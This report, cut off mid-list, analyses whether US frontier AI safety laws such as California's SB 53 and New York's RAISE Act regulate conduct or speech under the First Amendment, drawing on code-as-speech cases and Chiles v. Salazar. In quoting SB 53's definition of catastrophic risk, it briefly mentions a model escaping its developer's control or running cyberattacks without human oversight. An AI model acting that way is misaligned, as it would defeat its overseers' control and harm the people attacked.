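# Regulating AI Training, Compute and Deployment as Conduct Rather Than Speech

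## What AI safety rules regulate and how American courts review burdens on speech

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that by October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Critics object that such laws restrict speech. Defenders reply with what this report calls the conduct argument, which holds that an AI safety rule regulates what developers do rather than what anyone says, and burdens speech only incidentally, so courts should review it leniently or not at all. The strength of this argument depends on which step in making a model the rule affects and on how American courts classify burdens on speech.

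### From data to deployment

To build a frontier model, a developer gathers text, computer code, images and other data, filters them and converts them into numbers. The developer then carries out a training run, the computation that fits the model to those data. For a language model, the training program has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, so engineers do not choose the weights individually. The final weights and the model's architecture, the fixed plan of its calculations, together determine how it behaves. Developers usually add further rounds of training so that the model follows instructions, solves harder problems and refuses some requests.

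Laws measure the size of a training run by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations and count later rounds of training towards the total. Reaching it would take about two months for 20,000 processors running continuously, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The threshold is a rough proxy for danger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, reports that the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above it in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed the White House a month earlier, so either the threshold or outsiders' estimates of compute miss some of the models that matter most.

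Before release, developers test the model for dangerous capabilities. Specialists may spend weeks trying to get it to design a pathogen or break into a computer network. The developer can then add safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, or training that makes refusals more reliable. Meanwhile, it has to secure the weights, a file that a thief could copy and use to run the model without the filters. The last step is deployment, making the model available to users. A developer can offer the model through an online service, which keeps the weights on its own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

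### Five model rules and their place in current law

A legislature could attach a duty at almost any of these steps. Five simplified rules cover most of what lawmakers have tried or proposed:

- a training licence: no training run above a compute threshold without government approval;
- a weight-security duty: the developer must protect its weights against theft and tampering;
- a test-and-hold rule: no deployment until the developer has tested for dangerous capabilities and contained the ones it finds;
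- a publication duty: the developer must publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks;
- a cloud identity rule: companies that rent out computing power must verify and record who their customers are, much as banks do.

Only the publication duty is plainly law today. California enacted it in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, most of which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how they test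 for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about the results, and how they secure unreleased weights.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

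SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to give basic facts, such as intended uses, while large ones must also summarise their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The Attorney General enforces the Act through civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

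New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's definitions and framework duty almost word for word. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the usual deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois passed a similar statute in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent compliance audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois statute also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

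The duty to secure model weights exists in a weaker form in California and New York. Each state requires a large developer to describe its security practices in its framework and then follow them. Neither state prescribes a level of security, so the developer's obligations depend on what it commits to. In New York, the Attorney General can penalise a company for failing to comply with its own framework.

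The same mechanism creates a weak form of test-and-hold. A company must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but neither Act forbids releasing a model that did badly. If the company promises in its framework to withhold such a model, the promise presumably binds it until it amends the framework, which it may do if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

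SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, centred on a real test-and-hold rule. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the rule. A developer would have had to certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. If it could not, it would have had to put precautions in place against such use. Since nobody can enforce precautions on a downloaded copy, a developer that could not certify its model would probably have had to keep the weights private.

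Federal policy has gone back and forth on holding models before release. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

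Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), which recounts the episode, doubts that a review backed by such a threat is really voluntary. That doubt seems fair, but the directive was an order to one company, not a test that every model must pass.

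Later federal steps are promises or bills. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In Congress, a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and a House bill would let it shut down or restrict risky ones (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws, with risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under one national standard (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte,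 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

None of these measures is a training licence. CSIS recalls that OpenAI favoured licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the idea has since lost support. The closest provision in state law is a section of the RAISE Act that bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration requirement, since the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the section gives officials no power to judge the model or refuse the company. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

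The cloud identity rule has not succeeded in the states either. SB 1047 would have placed know-your-customer duties on operators of computing clusters, but the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers. The Commerce Department proposed a federal version covering foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024.

### Coverage, content and the three levels of scrutiny

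The first question in a First Amendment case is whether the amendment covers the activity at all. It does not cover price-fixing, even when two gas stations agree on the price by email. Activity that is covered is not always protected from regulation. The amendment covers a concert in a public park, for example, but the city can still require the band to turn down its amplifiers.

When the First Amendment covers an activity, how strictly a court reviews a rule depends largely on why the rule applies to that activity. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject, message or communicative effect, such as a town ordinance that allows "for sale" signs all year but political signs for only two weeks. A content-neutral rule burdens speech for reasons unrelated to what is said, such as a ban on all amplified music in a town park after ten at night.

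The sign ordinance would face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) observe in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive this test. Keeping streets tidy is hardly a compelling interest, and it does not justify treating political signs differently from other signs that clutter the streets just as much.

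The noise limit would get intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to further an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive means, so the town can defend its ten o'clock limit even if an eleven o'clock limit might have been enough.

Rational-basis review is the most lenient standard. A fire code that requires every shop to have a second exit applies to bookshops too. The First Amendment fully protects the books, but the code doesn't regulate them, so a bookseller who sued would have to show that the code bears no rational relation to any legitimate government aim.

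The publication duty is a form of forced disclosure, which complicates this scheme. A law that makes a company publish something dictates content, so courts start with strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two less demanding tests for commercial speech, which is roughly speech tied to a sale. The *Central Hudson* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny. Under the even more lenient *Zauderer* test, the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

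Courts disagree about where each test applies. When the developer xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires summaries of training data, a federal judge declined in March 2026 to block the law. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than the more lenient test and warned that xAI might still win. The case is on appeal.

### The conduct argument in four premises

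Salib and colleagues wrote in defence of SB 1047, but their reasoning reaches well beyond that bill. Put in general form, the conduct argument has four premises:

1. The regulated act is not itself expression.
2. If expression suffers, the burden is incidental.
3. The reason for the rule is unrelated to what is expressed.
4. The burden is no greater than needed.

The first premise could be enough on its own to uphold the regulation. If training a model or copying its weights is not expression, and regulating it burdens no one's expression, the First Amendment doesn't apply and courts would use only rational-basis review. Salib and colleagues argue that no human writes or can read the weights, so they carry no message from one person to another. They make a similar argument about a model's answers, which include facts its makers never knew and opinions they may reject.

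They do not rely on this premise alone, because they accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional and that tools for making expression deserve some protection. The other three premises are a fallback. These premises follow the form of intermediate scrutiny that courts take from *United States v. O'Brien*, the Supreme Court's 1968 decision on burning a draft card.

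The professors illustrate the fallback with an analogy. In a dry year, a state bans outdoor fires, which temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. Burning an effigy is expressive conduct because it is meant to convey a message that onlookers are likely to understand. A court would still uphold the ban because it is aimed at wildfires, affects the protesters only incidentally, and covers no more than the danger requires.

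Now suppose the state bans only the burning of effigies of the governor. These fires are no more dangerous than others, so the state must be singling them out for their message, which makes the rule content-based. Premise 3 therefore fails, and strict scrutiny follows almost by definition.

Or suppose the state doesn't regulate fires but forbids anyone to publish instructions for lighting them. Its purpose is still fire prevention, and it may not object to anyone's opinions. But the rule now works by stopping speech, so the burden on speech is no longer a side effect, and Premise 2 fails. The rule is also content-based, because the state has to read a text to know whether it contains the forbidden instructions. That again usually means strict scrutiny. There are exceptions, since a direct limit on speech can still be content-neutral, like the ban on late amplified music, and restrictions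 on advertising ordinarily get intermediate scrutiny.

The consequences are less serious if either of the other two premises is false. Courts will strike down a rule that burdens more speech than necessary, even under intermediate scrutiny, but the legislature can narrow it and try again. Salib and colleagues give the example of a regulator who rejects every safety certificate without reading it. If the regulated act is expressive conduct, as burning a draft card was, courts still apply intermediate scrutiny so long as the government's reasons for regulating it are unrelated to what it expresses.

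The main danger for defenders of AI safety rules is a ruling that releasing model weights is fully speech, as publishing a book is. A rule aimed at releasing weights would then be aimed at speech, and defenders would find it very hard to argue that its burden on speech is incidental. Two Supreme Court cases from outside AI bear on these points. *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, about the sale of pharmacy records, concerns whether information itself counts as speech, and *Chiles v. Salazar*, about talk therapy, concerns when a burden on speech is incidental.

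## Whether training a model or releasing its weights is expression

Whether premise 1 holds depends on the act, because training a model, storing its weights, publishing them and answering a user's question have little in common as communication. Courts readily treat print, film and music as speech. For other acts, such as wearing an armband in protest, they use a test from two cases about flags.

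### The test for expressive conduct

In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed a college student's conviction for misusing the American flag, which he had hung upside down from his apartment window with a peace sign taped to it. The Court found the act expressive because he intended to convey a particular message and, in the circumstances, people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court applied the same two-part test to a man who burned a flag at a demonstration during the 1984 Republican convention, and again found the act expressive. It also repeated an older warning that intending to express an idea is not enough to turn any conduct into speech. Whoever claims that an act is expressive has to show it, so in a dispute over AI the burden would fall on the developer.

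Running a training job fails on both counts. Processors adjust billions of numbers in a locked building with no audience, and the developer wants a working model. An artist might train a small model in a gallery, on paintings copied without permission, to protest such copying, and a court could well call that expressive. Such a protest is unlikely at 10^26 operations because training at that scale is very expensive.

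Storing the weights conveys nothing to anyone, but the law sometimes protects possession because of what is possessed. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* for broad protection of AI but admits that *Stanley* reads partly as a case about the privacy of the home, which a data centre lacks. A developer who relied on *Stanley* would also have to show that weights are the same kind of thing as films.

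Publishing the weights is a closer case. A developer may publish them to make a point about openness, but that point is in the announcement, and people download the file to run it. A university group that releases a small model's weights so that others can check a published result has a better claim that the release is expression, because the weights are then part of a scientific argument.

A chatbot's answers are in English and the reader understands them, so the second question is easy. The first is harder because it is unclear whether any person intended to convey that particular message.

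*Spence* does not settle the matter, though. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court said that strictly requiring a particular message would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse unprotected. So a developer would do better to argue that weights or answers should be treated like print and music, which are protected without anyone having to identify a message. The closest precedents for this argument concern software.

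### When courts treat code as speech

The early software cases grew out of export controls on encryption. Judge Krause (2026) reviewed them for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, and found that they support the slogan "code is speech" less than people who cite them tend to assume. Much depends on whether a program is in source code or object code. Programmers read and write source code, in languages such as Python. A computer generally cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, which is meant for machines.

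In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method without first getting a government licence. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, sided with him. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses exactly and let colleagues check them. It expressed no opinion on object code, because the record had no evidence on whether people used it expressively. One judge dissented, arguing that encryption code is a tool, even if academics sometimes share it with one another. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* has no force as precedent.

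The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), where another professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Under its approach, the code's ability to encrypt messages matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it under intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

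In the same year, the Second Circuit decided *CFTC v. Vartuli*, which concerned a program that told its users when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller advertised it as a system to follow without second-guessing. The court held that instructions sold on those terms were not protected speech, even though they consisted of words and a person carried them out, because the customer was acting as mechanically as a circuit would. The Second Circuit built on this in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where it treated a programmer's commands to a computer as never protected by the First Amendment.

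*Vartuli* matters more for AI now that models can take actions as well as produce text. When an AI agent sends commands to a server, those commands are not speech under the Second Circuit's reasoning, because the recipient is a machine. A student who asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War is in a different position, because the student thinks about the reply. A user who pastes a model's code into a computer without reading it falls between these two cases, but seems much like the futures trader in *Vartuli*.

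### Defense Distributed and the five factors

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped supplying the files to the state's residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to distribute to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a manufacturer's licence any digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun or gun part. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued in a lawsuit that all computer code is protected expression. A federal court dismissed their complaint, and the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal on February 12, 2026.

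Judge Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code. But a court may not assume that it does, because code is inherently functional, and code with no expressive purpose, use or intent is outside the amendment. To decide, a court has to look at five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what;
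- the purpose for which the code operates;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. Composing and playing music are always expressive, and a written score cannot carry out an unexpressive task, whereas code can. Code's ability to teach something is also not enough to make it expression. Krause cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of kicking someone in the shins. She also compares code to navigational charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they are full of information.

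The Third Circuit held only that the complaint never explained which of the company's many files the statute reached or what those files expressed, not that files for printing guns fall outside the First Amendment. Some of the company's files were plain text about federal gun laws, and the statute does not cover those. The trial court had invited the challengers to add the missing facts, and they refused.

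The challengers have now asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 26-184). Blackman and Flores (2026), in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the Third Circuit has split from the Sixth over when courts should consider what code does. Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, the government must justify its rule once a challenger shows that source code communicates, whereas in the Third Circuit a challenger can lose before the government has justified anything. According to the petition, the gun files don't run by themselves and only store information, as blueprints do. The petition also reports that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five factors within two weeks, in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*.

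The Third Circuit openly rejected the *Junger* court's reasoning, so the two courts do disagree. The petition's wider claim of a consensus among appeals courts is weaker. It cites *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), but the government had conceded coverage there. The petition also begins with a dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey, which the Supreme Court could take up without addressing code. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

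The Third Circuit's rule does not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws. If judges there adopted it, most of the factors would count against protecting weights, because the file consists of numbers that a machine reads, and people use it by loading it into a program. The fourth factor is harder to apply because a language model's weights are used to produce text, whereas a gun file is used to make a gun. A developer could reasonably argue that a file whose whole function is to produce text isn't "purely functional" in the sense Krause meant. Whether weights are protected therefore depends partly on whether the model's answers are protected.

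### Weights and answers without an author

Salib and colleagues argue that nobody writes model weights and that nobody can read them. On reading, they pointed out in 2024 that leading specialists had needed months to begin unpacking one medium-sized model. But specialists may get better at this, and it would be odd if a file became speech because someone had invented better tools for reading it. The claim that nobody writes weights is stronger, because it would hold even if they were perfectly legible. They would still be a record of what had proved useful for predicting text during training, and no one would have composed them to tell anyone anything.

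Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, makes the parallel argument about a model's answers by comparing chatbots with video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011. In *Papers, Please*, the player is a border officer in a totalitarian state, and the designer created the encounters so that together they convey a view of totalitarianism. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, wants a system that can discuss nearly anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers presumably had no message to convey about it.

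Developers do shape their models. They can fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of chosen examples, or have people rate its answers so that it learns to produce some kinds more than others. Salib likens this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said it herself, and she may not even like Aunt Jennifer. A model trained to hold Buddhist values will still mostly produce text about other subjects, such as the weather, mathematics and the Beatles.

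Salib also thinks that a model's answers are not the user's speech. If Amber asks Betty for a haiku, Betty writes it, and if Amber asks GPT-4 instead, GPT-4 writes it. The model has no constitutional rights, and a corporation's speech rights derive from those of its people, so in Salib's view the company cannot claim the answers as its speech either.

Salib makes two concessions that limit how far regulators can rely on his argument. First, he allows that tuning a model might be expressive even if the resulting answers are not the tuner's speech. A person who marks one answer as better than another may be stating an opinion, or may be like a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake shoe. Salib prefers the factory comparison but does not defend that choice. Second, he accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to listening and to tools for making speech. A rule aimed at a model's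 answers would therefore often face intermediate scrutiny even if the rest of his argument is right.

### Editors, listeners and "pure speech"

The developers' best recent precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of what the laws covered. But a majority explained that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is itself expression, as editing a newspaper is.

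Barthold applies this to AI, arguing that developers make editorial choices when they select training data, decide which answers to reward and set limits on what the model will discuss. One of his examples is from early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and ethnically diverse Founding Fathers. He argues that people were angry with Google because they understood that the pictures reflected opinions Google controlled.

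They may well have been right, but the example is weaker evidence about weights than about products. Google had apparently been rewriting users' requests behind the scenes to ask for more diversity, which was a setting in the service around the model. Blame also doesn't establish authorship, since people blame parents for a child's rudeness too.

*Moody* also left open whether some automated choices are expressive. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. A federal judge in Florida drew on Barrett's question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot. The judge declined, at that early stage of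 the case, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Barthold replies to Barrett that some human choice anywhere in the chain should be enough, provided the end product is expressive. Pollock did not have to plan every drip for his paintings to count as expression. But many business decisions also lie somewhere in the chain, and this test might protect them too. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson favour protection but acknowledge this difficulty in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). Hiring and firing affect what a company says, but the First Amendment presumably does not protect every dismissal. The three authors leave the developer's own rights as a hard question and rely mainly on the rights of users.

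Volokh and colleagues start from the fact that the First Amendment protects hearing as well as speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people who wanted to read it, not those of the foreign governments that sent it. Similarly, a state could not ban Machiavelli's books on the ground that dead authors have no rights. If a state restricted what chatbots may tell people about abortion or climate change, readers would lose arguments that might have persuaded them, regardless of who or what wrote those arguments. Volokh and colleagues add that people also use AI to draft and edit their own work, and courts have protected cameras and recorders because they too help people create speech.

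Listeners' interest in receiving speech seems to be the best argument for covering a model's answers, because it does not depend on identifying an author. Salib accepts this interest but disputes how much protection it earns. The precedents leave room for both views. Seven years after *Lamont*, the Court acknowledged that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist but still let the government keep him out of the country. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes scholars as still divided over whether users' rights protect AI output. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects broad protection for AI output but thinks that established exceptions such as defamation would still apply.

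None of this applies directly to the weights, since nobody reads them. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) nonetheless argues that a language model's weights are "pure speech", because the training data are speech, choosing the data takes editorial judgment, and the weights encode the result. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws on a model's size, development or distribution. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the raw numbers, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either.

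The comparison between weights and a compact disc is the weak point in Paradis's argument, because a disc decodes to the same song each time, while weights don't decode into any particular text. Paradis grants that weights abstract from their sources far more than ordinary compression does. He answers that existing law makes no distinction on that basis, which is fair, but may only mean that courts haven't yet had to make one. His use of *Moody* is also a problem, because the platforms in that case presented their selection of posts to readers, and a developer usually doesn't present its selection of training data to anyone.

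Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, divide a model into the same parts as Paradis does but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. They think the weights probably get no protection, because weights instruct a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architect may express something in the building's design but not in its lift shafts and fire exits. Paradis treats algorithms as instructions for doing something, and would generally apply only intermediate scrutiny to laws on them and reserve strict scrutiny for laws on weights.

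Mark and Scher disagree with Paradis because they ask whether people use a model to communicate with each other, while Paradis asks whether it was made out of communication. Courts in the software cases have mostly asked the first question, which favours Mark and Scher, although the two overstate *Bernstein* when they write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code. If Mark and Scher are right, a state could require a developer to keep its weights private with little First Amendment risk, but a ban on the developer's researchers publishing their training methods would be harder to defend.

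### A protein model and a party chatbot

Different kinds of models have very different claims to protection. A protein-design model, for example, learns from the structures of known proteins and proposes new ones. Its output is a string of letters standing for amino acids, which a laboratory can use to make a molecule. Salib and colleagues name protein design as a use of AI that expresses nothing. Paradis leaves such models out of his argument and assumes that they get whatever protection scientific data get. Those data may get some protection, since a scientist who publishes a protein's structure in a journal is plainly speaking. But a rule on training the model or securing its weights would have little to do with publishing in a journal.

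Suppose a small political group fine-tunes a chatbot on its own pamphlets, writes hundreds of model answers by hand, tests the result until its answers support the group's position on every issue, and puts it on the group's website. Volokh and colleagues think such a model may well be a conduit for its makers' ideas. It also fits the *Spence* test well, because the group intends a message and visitors will understand it. Paradis mentions a similar real chatbot, which the Chinese Communist Party built to represent "Xi Jinping Thought".

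Salib would reply that even this chatbot will mostly talk about other things, but that seems less convincing here than for a general assistant. A party newspaper is still the party's newspaper when it also prints the weather and the football results. Its editors approve each page, and nobody approves each of a chatbot's answers, but the group has done everything it can to control what the chatbot will say about politics.

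Today's frontier models fall between these two but are closer to the general assistant. Their developers tune them to have a certain manner and values and to refuse certain requests, but users choose the subject. A court could find that the tuning is expressive and the training run is not, even though the same company did both on the same machines.

### If the First Amendment covers answers but not training

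Under current law, courts could plausibly hold that the First Amendment gives a chatbot's answers at least some protection, for the sake of the people who read them, but does not protect the computation that produced the model. A state may likewise limit what a paper mill discharges into a river, even though newspapers need paper, because making paper is not speech.

Such a split would help most with rules that don't affect a model's outputs. Requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities, or developers to protect their weights from theft, doesn't change what any model outputs. The security requirement would be harder to defend if its standard were so high that nobody could publish weights and still comply. It would then in effect restrict publication, which would revive the dispute over whether weights are speech.

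A training licence is a harder case. It regulates computation, but if the government refuses the licence, no one will ever read the answers the model would have given. Barthold would invoke *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books they had not read. Sellers would have stocked fewer books, and the public would have lost lawful ones along with the obscene. Defenders of a licence can answer that liability under the ordinance depended on what the books contained, while a licence based on the security of the data centre would not depend on what the model says. Either way, the dispute is then over whether the loss of the answers is incidental, rather than whether training is expression.

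Whether a test-and-hold rule restricts speech depends largely on what the testers find. If a model fails because it can break into a network by itself, the dangerous output is commands to machines, which *Vartuli* suggests are not speech. If it fails because it writes clear instructions for growing a pathogen, the dangerous output is text that a person reads. Premise 1 does not support the publication duty, whatever courts decide about models, because that duty makes a company write a document for the public.

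Lawmakers could also misuse the split. For example, a state could forbid developers to train models on newspaper articles that criticize the governor. The ban would regulate only computation, during which no one speaks to anyone, and premise 1, read literally, would be true of it. A court seems very unlikely to uphold the ban for that reason, because its whole purpose is to change what people later read.

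## When a burden on speech counts as incidental

A speed limit delays newspaper vans, but nobody thinks it abridges the freedom of the press. Premise 2 of the conduct argument is that AI safety rules are similar, in that they may burden some speech but only incidentally. Courts use "incidental" more narrowly than ordinary English, in which it would mean that the legislature was aiming at something else, and a lot depends on whether a rule fits the narrower meaning. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has reviewed incidental burdens sometimes under intermediate scrutiny and sometimes under something close to rational-basis review.

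The leading authority is now *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided eight to one on March 31, 2026. The Court rejected a version of the conduct argument that two lower courts had accepted.

### Colorado's conduct argument

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats her clients only by talking to them. In 2019, the state banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors. The law defined this as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. It expressly let counsellors offer acceptance and support, and assist someone going through a gender transition. A counsellor who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of her licence.

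Chiles said that some of her young clients came to her wanting to reduce same-sex attraction or feel at home in their bodies, and that she wanted to help them. She objected to the state's ban only as it applied to talk, not to its coverage of electric shocks and other physical methods.

The trial court and the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, both refused to block the law. They accepted that Chiles only talked and that the law limited what she could say. But they reasoned that the law mainly regulated professional conduct, by determining which treatments a counsellor may give, and that any effect on her speech was incidental. So they applied rational-basis review, which the law easily passed.

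Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, gave two main reasons for reversing. First, Chiles does nothing but speak, so the law as applied to her regulated only speech, and calling that speech a "treatment" did not turn it into conduct. Second, the law allowed a counsellor to tell a gay teenager that she would help him accept his orientation, but not that she would help him change it. The Court calls this viewpoint discrimination, which it regards as an especially serious kind of content-based regulation.

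Den Haese notes in *The First Amendment in Therapy* that the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter review to the law, but that their reasoning casts doubt on similar laws in more than two dozen states.

### What the law does in the case at hand

Colorado also argued that its law mostly regulates conduct and only sometimes speech, because it covers a wide range of treatments, many of them physical. The Court replied that a judge has to ask whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand, whatever it regulates in most cases, and that for Chiles it regulated only speech. If talk therapy were merely speech incident to an activity, a state could say the same of teaching or protesting, which are activities too.

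Gorsuch took this from *Cohen v. California* (1971). In April 1968, Paul Cohen stood in a corridor of the Los Angeles courthouse wearing a jacket that said "Fuck the Draft". He threatened nobody and made no loud noise. A court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace by "offensive conduct", under a section of the penal code that also punished fighting and firing guns in the street. That section usually regulated conduct, but the Supreme Court found that California had punished Cohen only for communicating, and it reversed the conviction. It contrasted him with O'Brien, who had burned his draft card. A state can identify and forbid the destruction of a draft card without knowing what the act means, but California had nothing to punish Cohen for except the words on his jacket. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, calling the episode "mainly conduct, and little speech".

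The rule in *Chiles* was not new, because the Court had taken the same approach in *Cohen* and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned expert advice to terrorist groups. The rule also benefits states. Colorado can still punish a counsellor who gives electric shocks, because applying the law to her would regulate conduct. Similarly, if a court found that one section of an AI statute restricted speech, that finding would be no reason to disturb another section about guarding model weights.

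### The two routes to an incidental burden

Gorsuch then explained when a burden on speech really is incidental to conduct. A law can qualify by either of two routes:

- the law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct;
- the law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content.

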